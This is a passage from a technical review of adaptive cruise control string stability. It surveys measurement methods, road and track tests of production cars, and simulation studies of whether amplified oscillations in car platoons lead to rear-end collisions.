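A car may also follow differently while its leader brakes, so the researchers repeated the calculation in a window that moves along the record. In one test run, the gain reached 2.5 as the leader slowed. This may be too high, because the calculation divides the follower's total signal power by the leader's and so counts motion the leader didn't cause as amplification.

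The method needs a leader whose speed varies. Behind a car on cruise control, it would divide the follower's oscillation by a number close to zero, so the relative-speed trace remains the better tool for detecting a car that oscillates even behind a steady leader.

Chae and Kim applied the Fourier transform to relative speed to see which frequencies go with danger. Risky stretches had more power, spread over more frequencies. Stretches with a larger share of power below 0.017 cycles per second (periods of a minute or more) tended to have a longer modified TTC, with a correlation of 0.31, and 0.41 in 140 further stretches. This is weak evidence that slow oscillations are safe, because they accepted stretches as short as 10 seconds, which cannot contain a one-minute oscillation. In a stretch that short, power in this band mostly reflects the average relative speed.

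### Noise, filters and sampling

Many recordings, especially those from video, contain only positions. Speed is then calculated as the rate of change of position, acceleration as the rate of change of speed, and jerk as the rate of change of acceleration, and each step enlarges the errors. If each position has a random error of 1 centimetre and there are ten readings a second, the calculated speed is off by about 0.14 metres per second, the acceleration by about 2.4 metres per second squared and the jerk by about 45 metres per second cubed. Errors of this size would hide the accelerations of both oscillations in the table. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) notes that accelerations from unsmoothed trajectories often exceed plausible limits, and *HERMES* (2026) notes that small position errors can also substantially change TTC and DRAC.

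Satellite receivers measure speed more accurately because they can measure it separately from position. *ULTra-AV* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines 13 public datasets of automated vehicles and lists the accuracy of the instruments. One receiver was accurate to 0.3 metres in position and 0.14 metres per second in speed. With one on each car and independent errors, the gap is accurate to about 0.4 metres and the relative speed to about 0.2 metres per second. That is more than accurate enough to measure the slow oscillation, but the fast one requires an accelerometer.

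Smoothing reduces noise but can also remove the signal. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) recommends smoothing accelerations over about 4 seconds, with less smoothing for speeds and less still for positions. A plain 4-second moving average shrinks the slow oscillation by less than 4 percent but removes the fast one, which even a 1-second average would remove. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) smooths satellite data over ten readings a tenth of a second apart, and a plain average over that window would cancel a once-a-second oscillation completely.

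Jerk figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the data were filtered. In *A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025), the jerk of combustion-engine cars ranged between −4 and 4 metres per second cubed before filtering, well over the comfort limit, and between −0.8 and 0.8 afterwards, well within it. Noise can also distort comparisons between human and automated driving. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) reported higher jerk for human drivers than for its simulated controllers, but the human figures came from drone video, and the paper acknowledges that noise may have inflated them.

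Filtering cannot recover oscillations that the sampling rate is too low to capture. Twelve of the 13 datasets in *ULTra-AV* have ten readings a second, and the other has one. At one reading a second, every reading of a once-a-second oscillation falls at the same point in the cycle, so the car seems to be driving steadily. Short recordings hide slow oscillations. Clips in two of the datasets last only 9.1 and 11 seconds, less than half of a 27-second cycle.

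### Variable driving and crashes

Asad Khattak's group at the University of Tennessee has linked variation in speed, acceleration and jerk, which it calls driving volatility, to real crashes. Kamrani, Arvin and Khattak (2018), in *Extracting useful information from connected vehicle data*, used two months of data from about 900 vehicles that made some 3.3 million passes through 116 intersections in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They calculated 37 measures of volatility for each intersection and compared them with its crash count, controlling for traffic and layout. Three measures were associated with more crashes: the shares of speed and acceleration readings far from the average, and the fluctuation of speed from one reading to the next. With 37 measures, about two would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if none were related to crashes.

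Wali and Khattak (2020), in *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems*, compared the volatility of driving before crashes and near-crashes with that of normal driving. Their data came from a US project that recorded about 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013, and included 1,877 crashes, 6,881 near-crashes and 32,721 stretches of normal driving. Emergency braking just before a crash would look like volatility, so they tried to separate a driver's normal style from last-moment evasion. Even the volatility attributed to normal style was higher before crashes and near-crashes. In school zones, a one-unit rise in the volatility of positive jerk was associated with a 0.053 increase in crash probability, and the increase for braking jerk was almost double. Crashes made up 4.5 percent of the sample, a far larger share than in everyday driving, so the 0.053 figure does not apply to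 everyday driving.

In *The relationship between driving volatility in time to collision and crash-injury severity*, Wali, Khattak and Karnowski (2020) calculated 16 volatility indices from the 30 seconds before each of 671 crashes from the same project. Higher volatility was associated with more severe crashes, and volatility in braking mattered more than volatility in speeding up. Because the study included only crashes, it cannot show whether volatility makes a crash more likely.

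Their indices are also poor measures of oscillation. Each is a standard deviation divided by an average, computed separately for speeding up and braking. That ratio is about 0.48 for any regular oscillation, whatever its size or period, so the slow and fast cars in the table would score the same.

All three studies concern human drivers, whose erratic driving may come from distraction or impatience, and either can cause crashes on its own. Neither affects an ACC controller that oscillates, so the link between erratic driving and crashes may not transfer.

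*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data than the earlier work but a narrower measure, hard braking. It compares hard-braking events, collected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after accounting for road type, ramps and lanes, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate was associated with about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California.

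The braking data come from one recent month and the crash data from a decade, so the comparison mostly reflects lasting features of the road. For example, one California segment where two busy freeways merge has more than 70 times the average freeway rate of hard braking. Because such data do not separate ACC from human driving, a controller's behavior would be hard to identify from them.

There is less evidence on rear-end crashes specifically. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight signalised intersections. Hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line correlated strongly with the crashes, perhaps because drivers there were reaching the back of a queue.

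*From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) computed a jerk-based measure of variability for automated cars in three datasets. The measure varied by less than 10 percent within most vehicles' drives, and the difference between two vehicles could exceed the difference between the automated and human-driven averages. The paper does not connect this variability to crashes.

### Closing acceleration

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, September 2026) presents a measure that covers the half of the cycle in which TTC has no value. It calculates what would happen if, at a given moment, the leader braked at 6 metres per second squared and the follower kept its current acceleration for a one-second reaction time, then braked equally hard. The risk score is the fraction of the gap that would be used up, from 0 to 1, where 1 means contact.

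Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres apart. Their relative speed is zero, so TTC is undefined and DRAC is zero. If the follower is holding its speed when the leader brakes, it stops 2 metres behind the leader, a score of 0.83. If it is instead accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, it hits the leader, even though the gap and both speeds are the same.

Laughter applied the measure to 745,540 instants of human car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51 percent of them, the follower was no faster than its leader. Nearly all of these scored above zero, and in 7.6 percent of them the imagined braking ended in a collision. Only about a third of the instants that the measure ranked in the most dangerous tenth were also in the most dangerous tenth by a version of TTC that includes acceleration.

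The recordings contain no crashes, so Laughter tested the idea in simulation, with a following car that reacted to its leader's braking. At gaps of 12 to 20 metres, the share of runs ending in contact rose from 22 percent at the lowest closing accelerations to 60 percent at the highest. Across all runs, the measure predicted contact in 16.5 percent, but 30.2 percent ended in contact because the simulated follower braked more gently than the measure assumes. The results also depend heavily on the assumed braking and reaction time. Across 27 combinations of these assumptions, the share of instants classed as safe by TTC but as collisions by the measure ranged from 0.3 to 66.4 percent.

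At an average speed of 30 metres per second and the 45-metre gap, the measure responds to both worked oscillations. A steady follower would score 0.67. In the slow oscillation, the score varies between 0.54 and 0.81, almost entirely because the speed and gap change. In the fast oscillation, it rises to 0.79 once every second, because the calculation assumes the momentary acceleration lasts a full second, when the real car would already have reversed it. A car whose gap changes by 2.5 centimetres therefore peaks at nearly the same score as one whose gap changes by 4 metres.

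## Tests of production cars on tracks and motorways

To find out whether a production car amplifies speed changes, researchers usually put it behind a lead car that runs through a planned series of speeds. The car's driver-assistance system follows the lead car while a human stays ready to brake. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* cites a 2003 study of three ACC cars whose measurements suggested large overshoots whenever the leader changed speed. Most later tests of production cars found the same. The strength of the amplification differs between tests and depends on the gap setting, how late and how gently the car responds, and how many cars are in the line.

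### Seven models from one year

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* reports tests of seven 2018 models from two makes, six with combustion engines and one hybrid. The researchers drove them for more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car, with adaptive cruise control (ACC) at its shortest and longest gap settings. The lead car stepped between steady speeds from 35 to 75 mph, alternated between 55 mph and either 49 or 45 mph, and made five-second dips of 6 to 20 mph. Four of the models switch ACC off below 25 mph (40 km/h), so none of these runs reached the low speeds of queued traffic.

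The researchers then fitted the standard ACC formula, with a delay, to each car at each setting. The fitted time gaps ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 seconds at the shortest setting and from 1.7 to 2.1 seconds at the longest. The delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, and all fourteen fitted models were string unstable.

None of the cars was close to the threshold for string stability. For a car that responds instantly, string stability requires kd × tg + ½ × kp × tg² to be at least 1. With the fitted values, the sum is between 0.15 and 0.29 at the closest setting and between 0.28 and 0.45 at the longest. These cars would therefore amplify slow oscillations even without any delay, because their gains are too low for their time gaps.

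The longest setting helps less than the longer gap alone would, because the fitted gain on relative speed is lower there for all seven models. In one full-size sedan it falls by about half, from 0.338 to 0.167. If the sedan had kept its closest-setting gains at the longest gap, the sum would have been 0.80 instead of 0.37. Different combinations of parameters can fit the data similarly well, so the individual gains are less certain than the overall result. The delays are also uncertain, because the procedure capped them at 1 second and three of the fits reached 0.99. Those cars may respond later than their fitted delays.

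The researchers checked the result with the eight-car platoon described earlier. Seven sedans, with their ACC at the closest setting, followed a computer-controlled research car at 50 mph. The research car slowed quickly to 44 mph, and each sedan braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph. The 19 mph that Korbmacher and colleagues give in their review is the amount by which the slowdown grew, not its final size. If it grew by the same percentage at each car, that percentage would be about 23, not the 18 that the lower figure implies.

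When the researchers simulated the same platoon with the fitted formula, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph. The real cars amplified the slowdown more than the simulated ones, so the formula probably understates the instability.

The same group had earlier tested a 2015 electric luxury car in 18 runs, some at speeds as low as 5 mph. The models that best fit the data were also string unstable, although simulated platoons of the car damped some disturbances, as the gain formula predicts for fast ones.

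### How late the cars respond

At the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) drove five ACC cars from four manufacturers as a platoon. They report in *Empirical study on the properties of adaptive cruise control systems* that the cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. The cars followed at a little over 1 second at the closest setting and up to 3.5 seconds at the longest. The platoon was unstable after disturbances of various sizes. Even without anyone braking, the following cars amplified slight variations in the lead car's speed that came from the slope of the road.

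Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) describe how their group measures response time in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*. As in the Seoul expressway study, they shift one record in time against another until the two match best, but they compare the follower's acceleration with its speed relative to the car ahead, rather than the two cars' speeds.

The American sedan shows how much of such a response time can come from the control rule alone. With its fitted gains at the closest setting and no delay, its acceleration would still trail relative speed by about 2 seconds in an oscillation with a 30-second period. The lag arises because the car also corrects its gap, which is smallest a quarter of a cycle after the closing speed peaks. With a 12-second period, the lag would be only 0.4 seconds, so response times from tests with different disturbances are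 hard to compare. Another test of a single ACC car found a response time of 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, about the same as a human driver's, and the fitted delays in the American cars were all below 1 second. These figures can all be correct because a measured response time depends on the disturbance and includes the lag from the control rule as well as the delay.

A car whose response time exceeds its time gap gets too close to a slowing leader and has to drop below the leader's speed to recover. At their closest setting, all the AstaZero cars had response times longer than their time gaps. According to *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), field experiments by Li and colleagues in 2021 also showed that ACC response times often exceed the intended time gap.

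### Gap setting, speed and position in the line

In the 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues, a human driver led two ACC cars through a range of speeds and disturbances. The ACC cars were string unstable, and the degree of instability depended on the gap setting, the speed and what the leader did. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* and add that oscillation growth was progressive, meaning that it increased from the first ACC car to the second. Braking, acceleration and overshoot changed by less at the second car than at the first. Extending an average such as 23 percent per car to a longer line can therefore be misleading.

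Other researchers tested the gap setting with one human-driven car and two automated ones. Longer gaps made traffic more stable and reduced fuel use, but the road could carry fewer cars than it does with human drivers.

Ciuffo and colleagues tested the largest platoon of different production cars, at speeds closer to those in congested traffic. Over two days in October 2019, ten ACC cars followed a lead car at 30 to 60 km/h on two tracks at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. The cars came from different makes and included combustion, hybrid and battery-electric models. The researchers varied the order of the cars and their gap settings. They did not fit a formula to the data, so their results do not depend on how well one describes the cars.

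The platoon was string unstable again, so the American result was not peculiar to one model or to high speed. Whether a particular arrangement amplified disturbances depended on the gap settings and on how each manufacturer had designed its controller, and the researchers concluded that instability is not inherent in ACC. Slopes made the instability worse. The unstable runs also produced traffic hysteresis, meaning that at the same density the line carried a different flow while recovering from a slowdown than while slowing. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that wider use of such systems could increase energy use and create new safety risks. They infer the safety risks from how the cars moved, since the platoon had no collisions.

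In a test by AA4CC, a control-engineering group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, the lead car slowed from 60 to 50 km/h, held that speed for about five seconds and returned to 60. Cars near the tail slowed to 30 km/h, then sped up to about 80 before settling. Their drivers had set ACC to a cruising speed of 80, and the cars reached that limit while catching up. A driver who sets ACC well above the speed of traffic to avoid being left behind also allows the car to approach the queue at a higher speed.

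### Seven cars on Dutch motorways

For *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019) drove seven cars from Tesla, Audi, Mercedes and BMW in a platoon through ordinary traffic. The drive took place on 13 June 2018 and covered 465 km between Groningen and Rotterdam. The cars had Level 2 assistance, which controls speed and steering while the driver supervises, and all used the closest gap setting. The Dutch authorities let the platoon stay in the left lane and exceed the speed limit by about 10 km/h, and a professional driving instructor sat beside each driver.

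The platoon was hard to keep together because Dutch drivers follow so closely that other cars moved into the gaps left by even the closest ACC setting. The test drivers left the systems in control as much as they could, and in the one car with complete records, ACC determined the acceleration for 98 percent of the driving time.

The researchers describe several slowdowns that grew along the line:

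- The leader went from about 105 to 95 km/h, and two of the cars behind dropped to about 75.
- The leader went from 100 to about 70, and the last car dropped to about 40.
- A car ahead of the platoon slowed to 80 at a tunnel entrance, and the last car in the platoon dropped below 40 in otherwise free-flowing traffic.

The driver behind the platoon at the tunnel did not expect the last car to slow so much, and the researchers judged the situation dangerous. The risk here was that a human-driven car would hit the platoon from behind. Neither the last car's driver nor the driver at the front had done anything wrong.

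Cars in the platoon also came close to hitting the cars in front of them when the leader slowed, sped up and slowed again. The cars at the back were still accelerating to catch up when the cars ahead braked for the second time. ACC did not always detect this braking in time, and drivers stepped in because they believed their car would otherwise have hit the one ahead. The researchers suspect that weaker engines and aggressive following settings make this more likely, but they did not test that.

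These interventions are the most direct evidence from any of the tests that growing oscillations can lead towards a rear-end collision. The evidence is limited because it relies on drivers' judgements, and some drivers may have braked unnecessarily. The researchers do not report how small the gaps became. Equipment faults caused the loss of up to a quarter of the data, and the stability analysis is largely qualitative. The researchers concluded that platoons of more than three or four such cars are undesirable.

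### A car that never settled

The German test car mentioned earlier oscillated behind a leader travelling at constant speed, whereas the other tests in which production cars amplified a disturbance began with a change in the leader's speed. Researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came across the oscillation by accident in late November 2023.

The team had planned to study the newest Level 2 systems, including ones that change lanes automatically, and drove three cars for about 3,000 km over four working days. One driver noticed on the speedometer that the car never held a constant speed behind another car, and a colleague saw the same in the satellite speed readings. The team then changed its plan and had the oscillating car use ACC to follow an instrumented car. The instrumented car drove on cruise control along long stretches of motorway with nothing ahead to disturb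 it.

The researchers took 40 intervals at a range of speeds from these runs, subtracted the average speed from each, and fitted a sine wave to what remained. In the published version, the average swing is 0.87 metres per second (about 3 km/h) either side of the mean, with a period of about 27 seconds. Donà and colleagues gave 0.92 metres per second and the same period in an earlier abstract. The estimated fuel saving from removing the oscillation is 3.3 percent in the published version and about 1 percent in the abstract.

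The frequency of the oscillation varied by only about 1 percent from one interval to another, and its size had no detectable relation to the car's speed (the correlation was −0.01). The road is an unlikely cause, because bumps or slopes at fixed distances would produce a shorter period at higher speed. A constant size and period without any disturbance from the lead car is consistent with a limit cycle, which is an oscillation that sustains itself. This suggests that something in the car's control system was sustaining the motion, although the researchers did not identify it.

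In one run, the team placed the oscillating car in the middle of the line, and the car behind failed to damp the oscillation, which spread to it. A follower whose adaptive cruise control ignored small speed changes would have smoothed the oscillation out, but one recording is not enough to tell how common such systems are. The researchers used simulations to estimate what would happen in longer platoons.

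One of the three cars behaved this way, and the study does not name its make. This result shows that a car that fails to settle can reach the market and that its driver can notice the problem, but it does not show how common such cars are.

### Automated cars that barely amplified

Zheng and colleagues found much less instability when they ran six automated cars on a 1.5-kilometre straight track in China in October 2021. The cars did not use production ACC systems. Humans steered, and the researchers programmed the acceleration rule themselves, using the standard formula with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. A human-driven lead car on cruise control held 20 or 30 km/h.

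The six cars overshot a little as the platoon set off from a standstill. Afterwards their speeds varied very little, and the variation grew only slightly from car to car. The platoon's average speed had a standard deviation of about 0.2 km/h, and its length varied by less than a metre.

The researchers added human-driven cars to the line and repeated the runs with people driving the automated cars. When six of the nine followers were automated, the average speed varied by less than a third as much as it did with humans driving all nine. With six automated cars among 12 or 19 followers, oscillations grew about as much as they did with human drivers alone. The partly automated line of nine followers was also 27 to 30 percent longer than the all-human one, so part of its steadiness came from using more road.

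The simplest explanation for the contrast with the American platoon is that the lead car in the Chinese experiment never braked. Apart from the start, the cars had only their own small variations to amplify. The experiment resembles the German one, and it shows that these six cars could settle where the German car could not. The gain formula can estimate how they would handle a sudden 6 mph slowdown, which the experiment did not test. The table compares the six cars with the American sedan, using the fitted values for the sedan and a typical throttle and brake lag for the Chinese cars.

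| | Sedan, closest gap | Sedan, longest gap | Programmable cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 0.82 s | 2.05 s | 1.5 s |
| Gain on gap error (kp) | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.3 |
| Gain on relative speed (kd) | 0.338 | 0.167 | 0.3 |
| Delay or lag | 0.95 s delay | 0.99 s delay | 0.5 s lag |
| Stability sum (needs 1 without delay) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Largest gain per car | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Period at which it occurs | 35 s | 80 s | 15 s |
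| Growth over six cars | 4.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |

By this calculation the programmable cars are string unstable too, but only mildly. Their time gap lies between the sedan's two settings, so the gap alone does not explain the difference. They respond sooner than the sedan and correct errors in the gap much more strongly. If the gap is 3 metres too short, the programmable cars brake at 0.9 metres per second squared, which passengers would feel, while the sedan at its closest setting brakes at 0.16.

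Other comparisons with human drivers gave mixed results. In a motorway test by He and colleagues, three ACC cars drove between two human-driven ones and used 2.7 to 20.5 percent more energy than when people drove them. In the test of two automated cars at different gap settings, the cars always used less fuel than human-driven ones. Energy use is only an indirect sign of unsteady driving, and the two tests used different cars, roads and lead vehicles.

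### Newer cars

Production cars have changed since most of these tests. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, report a road test of a 2021 Tesla Model 3 driving behind two other cars. When the first car braked at 110 km/h, the middle car reacted very late. The Tesla slowed in response to the first car, which was not in its direct line of sight. The researchers attribute this to radar reflections that reach past the middle car. Responding to the second vehicle ahead gives a car more time to react, so the standard formula, which includes only the vehicle directly ahead, may describe it poorly. The researchers judged that Tesla had tuned the feature mainly for safety and not for smooth traffic.

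*Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* includes a more recent trial at urban speeds. A Tesla, with its gap control set to level 2, 4 or 7, followed a Subaru that slowed from 40 to 20 mph in steps and returned to 40. The paper is mainly about how the car handles junctions, and a trial with one automated follower cannot show how a line of such cars would behave.

Electric cars may follow better than combustion cars because their motors respond faster. Ciuffo and colleagues had that impression from the few they tested before the Hungarian campaign. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* compares the two types under ACC and reports smoother driving and over 85 percent fewer critical safety events for the electric cars. Its data come from OpenACC, a public collection of the European group's earlier test campaigns, so the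 result does not cover the newest models. A fast motor also does not guarantee string stability, since the 2015 electric luxury car was string unstable.

### Why the tests contain no collisions

None of these studies reports a collision, but all of them had people on board whose job was to prevent one. In the American platoon test, a safety supervisor was in radio contact with the drivers and a chase car followed at a distance. In the Netherlands, instructors were there to help the drivers, who had already used their cars for months. The absence of collisions shows that alert, trained people can manage an unstable platoon for a few hours. Ordinary drivers may be less prepared. One of the Dutch researchers, who works for a firm that trains people to use driver assistance, estimated from experience that 70 percent of owners use these systems incorrectly.

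The tests are also limited as evidence about driverless cars, because every car had a human driver supervising it. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature, so manufacturers had very few requirements to meet when designing it, whereas a driverless car is responsible for its own driving and must meet dedicated safety rules.

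## Simulations of whether growing oscillations end in collisions

In the road and track tests, people on board kept unstable platoons from colliding. Two simulation studies from 2024 disagree about what would happen if nobody stepped in. Donà and colleagues simulated ACC cars following a leader that oscillated like their German test car, and found that rear-end collisions rose substantially in long platoons. Montanino, Zaccaria and Punzo (2024), in *Nonlinear string stability analysis of car-following models*, found no collisions caused by growing oscillations until they delayed the simulated cars' responses.

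### Two sets of simulated platoons

Donà and colleagues used the two-part ACC rule and gave each car random settings within the realistic ranges listed earlier, including a sensing delay of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. No car could brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. The leader copied one of 15 mild speed disturbances from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In half of the runs, they added the 27-second oscillation to the leader's speed. They ran 1,200 simulations, with 20 random draws per case and platoons of 5 and 20 cars.

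The oscillation raised RMS acceleration by 50 percent in the five-car platoons and by 111 percent in the 20-car platoons. In the five-car platoons, traffic flow hardly changed, and the published version of the study reports only a marginal loss of safety. In the 20-car platoons, the ratio of the last car's slowdown to the leader's rose by 19 percent, flow fell by 1.5 percent, and collisions increased substantially.

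The length of the line matters because each car enlarges the oscillation. By the gain formula, extended to include the delay and lag, a car with every setting at the middle of its range enlarges a 27-second oscillation by about 9 percent. A swing of 0.92 metres per second at the front becomes 1.3 at the fourth follower and 4.9 at the nineteenth. The last gap varies by about 14 metres either way. That is harmless at 30 metres per second, where the average gap is nearly 60 metres, but at 8 metres per second the gap shrinks to only 3 metres. The random draws also include much worse cars. A car with the weakest response to relative speed, the strongest response to the gap, the shortest time gap and the longest delay would nearly double the oscillation on its own.

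Donà and colleagues warn that their simulation may exaggerate the problem, since real ACC cars probably ignore small changes in the leader's speed.

Montanino and colleagues used two standard car-following models, the Intelligent Driver Model and one that Gipps published in 1981. They drew parameter values from each model's whole range and tested platoons of identical cars for linear string stability. Then they had the leader brake from 10, 15 or 20 metres per second, harder each time. They ran each model as written and again with its braking capped at the limits in the ACC standard.

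The simulations were designed to find metastable platoons, which pass the linear test but amplify larger disturbances. With the Intelligent Driver Model, 14 to 17 percent of the linearly stable platoons were metastable under the more demanding of two braking patterns. A leader braking at about 0.6 metres per second squared could be enough to trigger the amplification, whereas the threshold with Gipps' formula was about 7, an emergency stop. With Gipps' formula, no platoon was metastable at the highest speed but 67 percent were at the lowest, so the linear test was least reliable in slow traffic.

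Cars in metastable and linearly unstable platoons did not collide when they responded instantly and could brake without limit. When braking was capped, collisions occurred, but the first car to collide was always the one directly behind the leader, where no following car had yet amplified the disturbance.

### Formulas that can crash and formulas that cannot

The absence of collisions in simulations with the Intelligent Driver Model is weak evidence about real cars, because the model is built to avoid them. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing call its braking strategy accident-free in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*. The formula divides the driver's desired gap by the actual gap and squares the result, so braking rises without limit as the actual gap shrinks toward zero. The desired gap also grows with closing speed.

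A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 2 metres behind a leader that is 3 metres per second slower, must brake at 2.25 metres per second squared to avoid contact. With typical settings from Treiber and colleagues, the Intelligent Driver Model brakes at about 160 metres per second squared, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity, which no tyre could deliver. The two-part ACC rule, with the values fitted to the mid-size SUV from the American tests at its closest setting, brakes at only 1.6 metres per second squared, so a simulated car that follows this rule can hit its leader.

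*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* simulated platoons made up of copies of each fitted car, using the 6 mph slowdown from the real platoon test. A run ended in failure when a car fell below its minimum ACC speed or a gap reached zero, and some runs did end in collisions. The mid-size SUV at its closest following setting failed first, in platoons of more than four vehicles. The hybrid hatchback completed every run with up to 15 vehicles, but all the models failed in longer platoons. The researchers caution that a simulated collision need not happen on the road, because their formula leaves out emergency braking.

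*Impacts of car-following models on simulation-based safety evaluation of freeways* also finds, more generally, that the choice of car-following formula inherently affects simulated safety results. It recommends accounting for this before claiming that a new vehicle technology is safer.

### Whether delay and braking limits settle the disagreement

Montanino and colleagues got very different results when they added a perception delay, so that cars responded to the traffic ahead as it had been a moment earlier. With a delay of 1 second or more, every linearly stable platoon became metastable at all three speeds, and almost all of them had a collision. This happened with both formulas, with and without capped braking. Cars could collide even with unlimited braking because the formula used a gap that had since shrunk.

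The extended abstract does not state whether the linear test included the delay. If the test left it out, some of these platoons may have been string unstable in the ordinary sense.

Treiber and colleagues had found a similar progression about two decades earlier. They simulated 100 cars behind a leader that slowed gently from 15.3 to 14 metres per second. As they lengthened the reaction time, the platoon went from stable to oscillating to colliding. When the simulated drivers responded to several vehicles ahead, long platoons stayed string stable with reaction times of up to 1.5 seconds, which equalled the drivers' time gap.

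Delay explains part of the disagreement between the 2024 studies. About two-thirds of the cars in Donà and colleagues' platoons sensed the car ahead at least 1 second late, and engine and brake lag added to that delay. By Montanino and colleagues' result, nearly every such platoon should have had a collision even without the added oscillation, but the oscillation added too many collisions for that to be true. The results probably differ because the lead car varied its speed only mildly in Donà and colleagues' study, while in Montanino and colleagues' study it braked harder and harder.

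Braking limits explain much less. Even a swing of 4.9 metres per second every 27 seconds requires a peak acceleration of only 1.1 metres per second squared, far below the cap of 5. Where long platoons collided, it was more likely because the ACC rule braked too little and too late than because the cars reached their braking limit.

Montanino and colleagues' delay results are also for platoons that had passed a linear test, whereas by a rough calculation only about one in a hundred of the cars that Donà and colleagues' ranges can produce would be string stable with the delay included. The collisions in Donà and colleagues' simulations therefore probably come from ordinary string instability and are weak evidence about metastability.

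### How late braking adds up along a line

Brill's 1972 model shows how a moderate stop can lead to a collision in a line of cars. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021) applies the model first to human drivers and then to ACC cars.

All the cars travel at the same speed until the leader brakes to a stop. Each follower waits out its reaction time and then brakes just hard enough to avoid contact. If its reaction time is longer than its time gap, it starts braking further along the road than the car ahead did, so it has less room and must brake harder. If its reaction time is shorter, it can brake more gently. These differences add up from car to car, and a collision happens when the total exceeds

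critical time = speed ÷ (2 × leader's braking) − speed ÷ (2 × hardest possible braking)

At 20 metres per second, with a leader that brakes at 3 metres per second squared and followers that can brake at up to 8, the critical time is about 2.1 seconds. If every follower reacts 0.2 seconds later than its time gap allows, the eleventh follower collides. A single distracted driver who reacts 2.1 seconds too late collides even if no delay has built up among the cars ahead.

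The paper compares the model, adjusted for differences in speed, with video of 51 stopping waves on a Minneapolis motorway. The model predicted no collision in any of the 35 waves that ended safely. It predicted a collision in all 11 waves in which a driver swerved out of the lane to escape, and in three of the five that ended in a collision. In one of the other two collisions, a driver had changed lanes suddenly, and in the other a driver apparently never reacted.

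For the automated version, the paper combines the car-following behavior of the American full-size sedan with the emergency braking of two 2017 Toyota Corollas, which took about 1.04 seconds to respond. At the sedan's longest setting, the time gap never falls below 2 seconds, and the chance that a stopping wave causes a collision is less than one in ten billion. At the closest setting, the time gap drops below the response time when there are roughly 33 to 45 cars per kilometre of lane, and the risk is highest at about 43. Denser traffic is safer in this model because slower cars have longer time gaps.

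The risk calculated at the closest setting may come from a misreading. The paper treats the sedan's fitted standstill distance of 8 metres as including the length of a car, but the researchers who fitted it defined it as the distance between bumpers. With their definition, the time gap never falls below about 1.15 seconds, so the emergency braking always responds in time and the calculated risk nearly disappears. The model also starts every car at the same speed, so it includes string instability only as a possible cause of the stopping wave and leaves out cars that are already too close because of an oscillation.

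### Whether string instability is necessary for a collision

Montanino and colleagues conclude that string instability is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rear-end collision. It is not sufficient, since many unstable platoons never collide, on the road or in simulation. But the study's own results contradict the claim that it is necessary. With capped braking, the car behind the leader collided without any amplification. With a delay, some collisions in linearly stable platoons at the lowest of the three speeds were also between the first two vehicles.

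In *Disturbances and safety analysis of linear adaptive cruise control for cut-in scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated another car moving into the gap in front of an ACC car. They chose settings that made the ACC string stable and free of any oscillation of its own, and assumed that the ACC car responded instantly. It was travelling at 20 metres per second and wanted a gap of 25 metres. They tried 57,600 combinations of gap and speed for the car cutting in. The ACC car hit it in 33 percent of them, and the gap fell below 2 metres in another 6 percent. When the other car also braked at 2 metres per second squared for four seconds after cutting in, the share of collisions rose to 43 percent.

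These figures are not crash rates, because the combinations include cars that cut in 5 metres ahead while almost stationary, which hardly ever happens. They do show that a string-stable controller can collide. Raising either gain made almost no difference to safety, while lengthening the time gap reduced the share of collisions from 27 to 19 percent in one set of runs. Li, Zhou and colleagues still expect a stable ACC to be safer in general than an unstable one.

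Davis's earlier simulation, in which string-stable cars with weak brakes came too close to each other, supports the same conclusion. Engineers who design platoon controllers treat string stability and collision avoidance as separate requirements. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) notes that string stability alone does not guarantee collision avoidance, and aims to guarantee both for vehicles with different braking limits. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) makes the same point about emergency manoeuvres.

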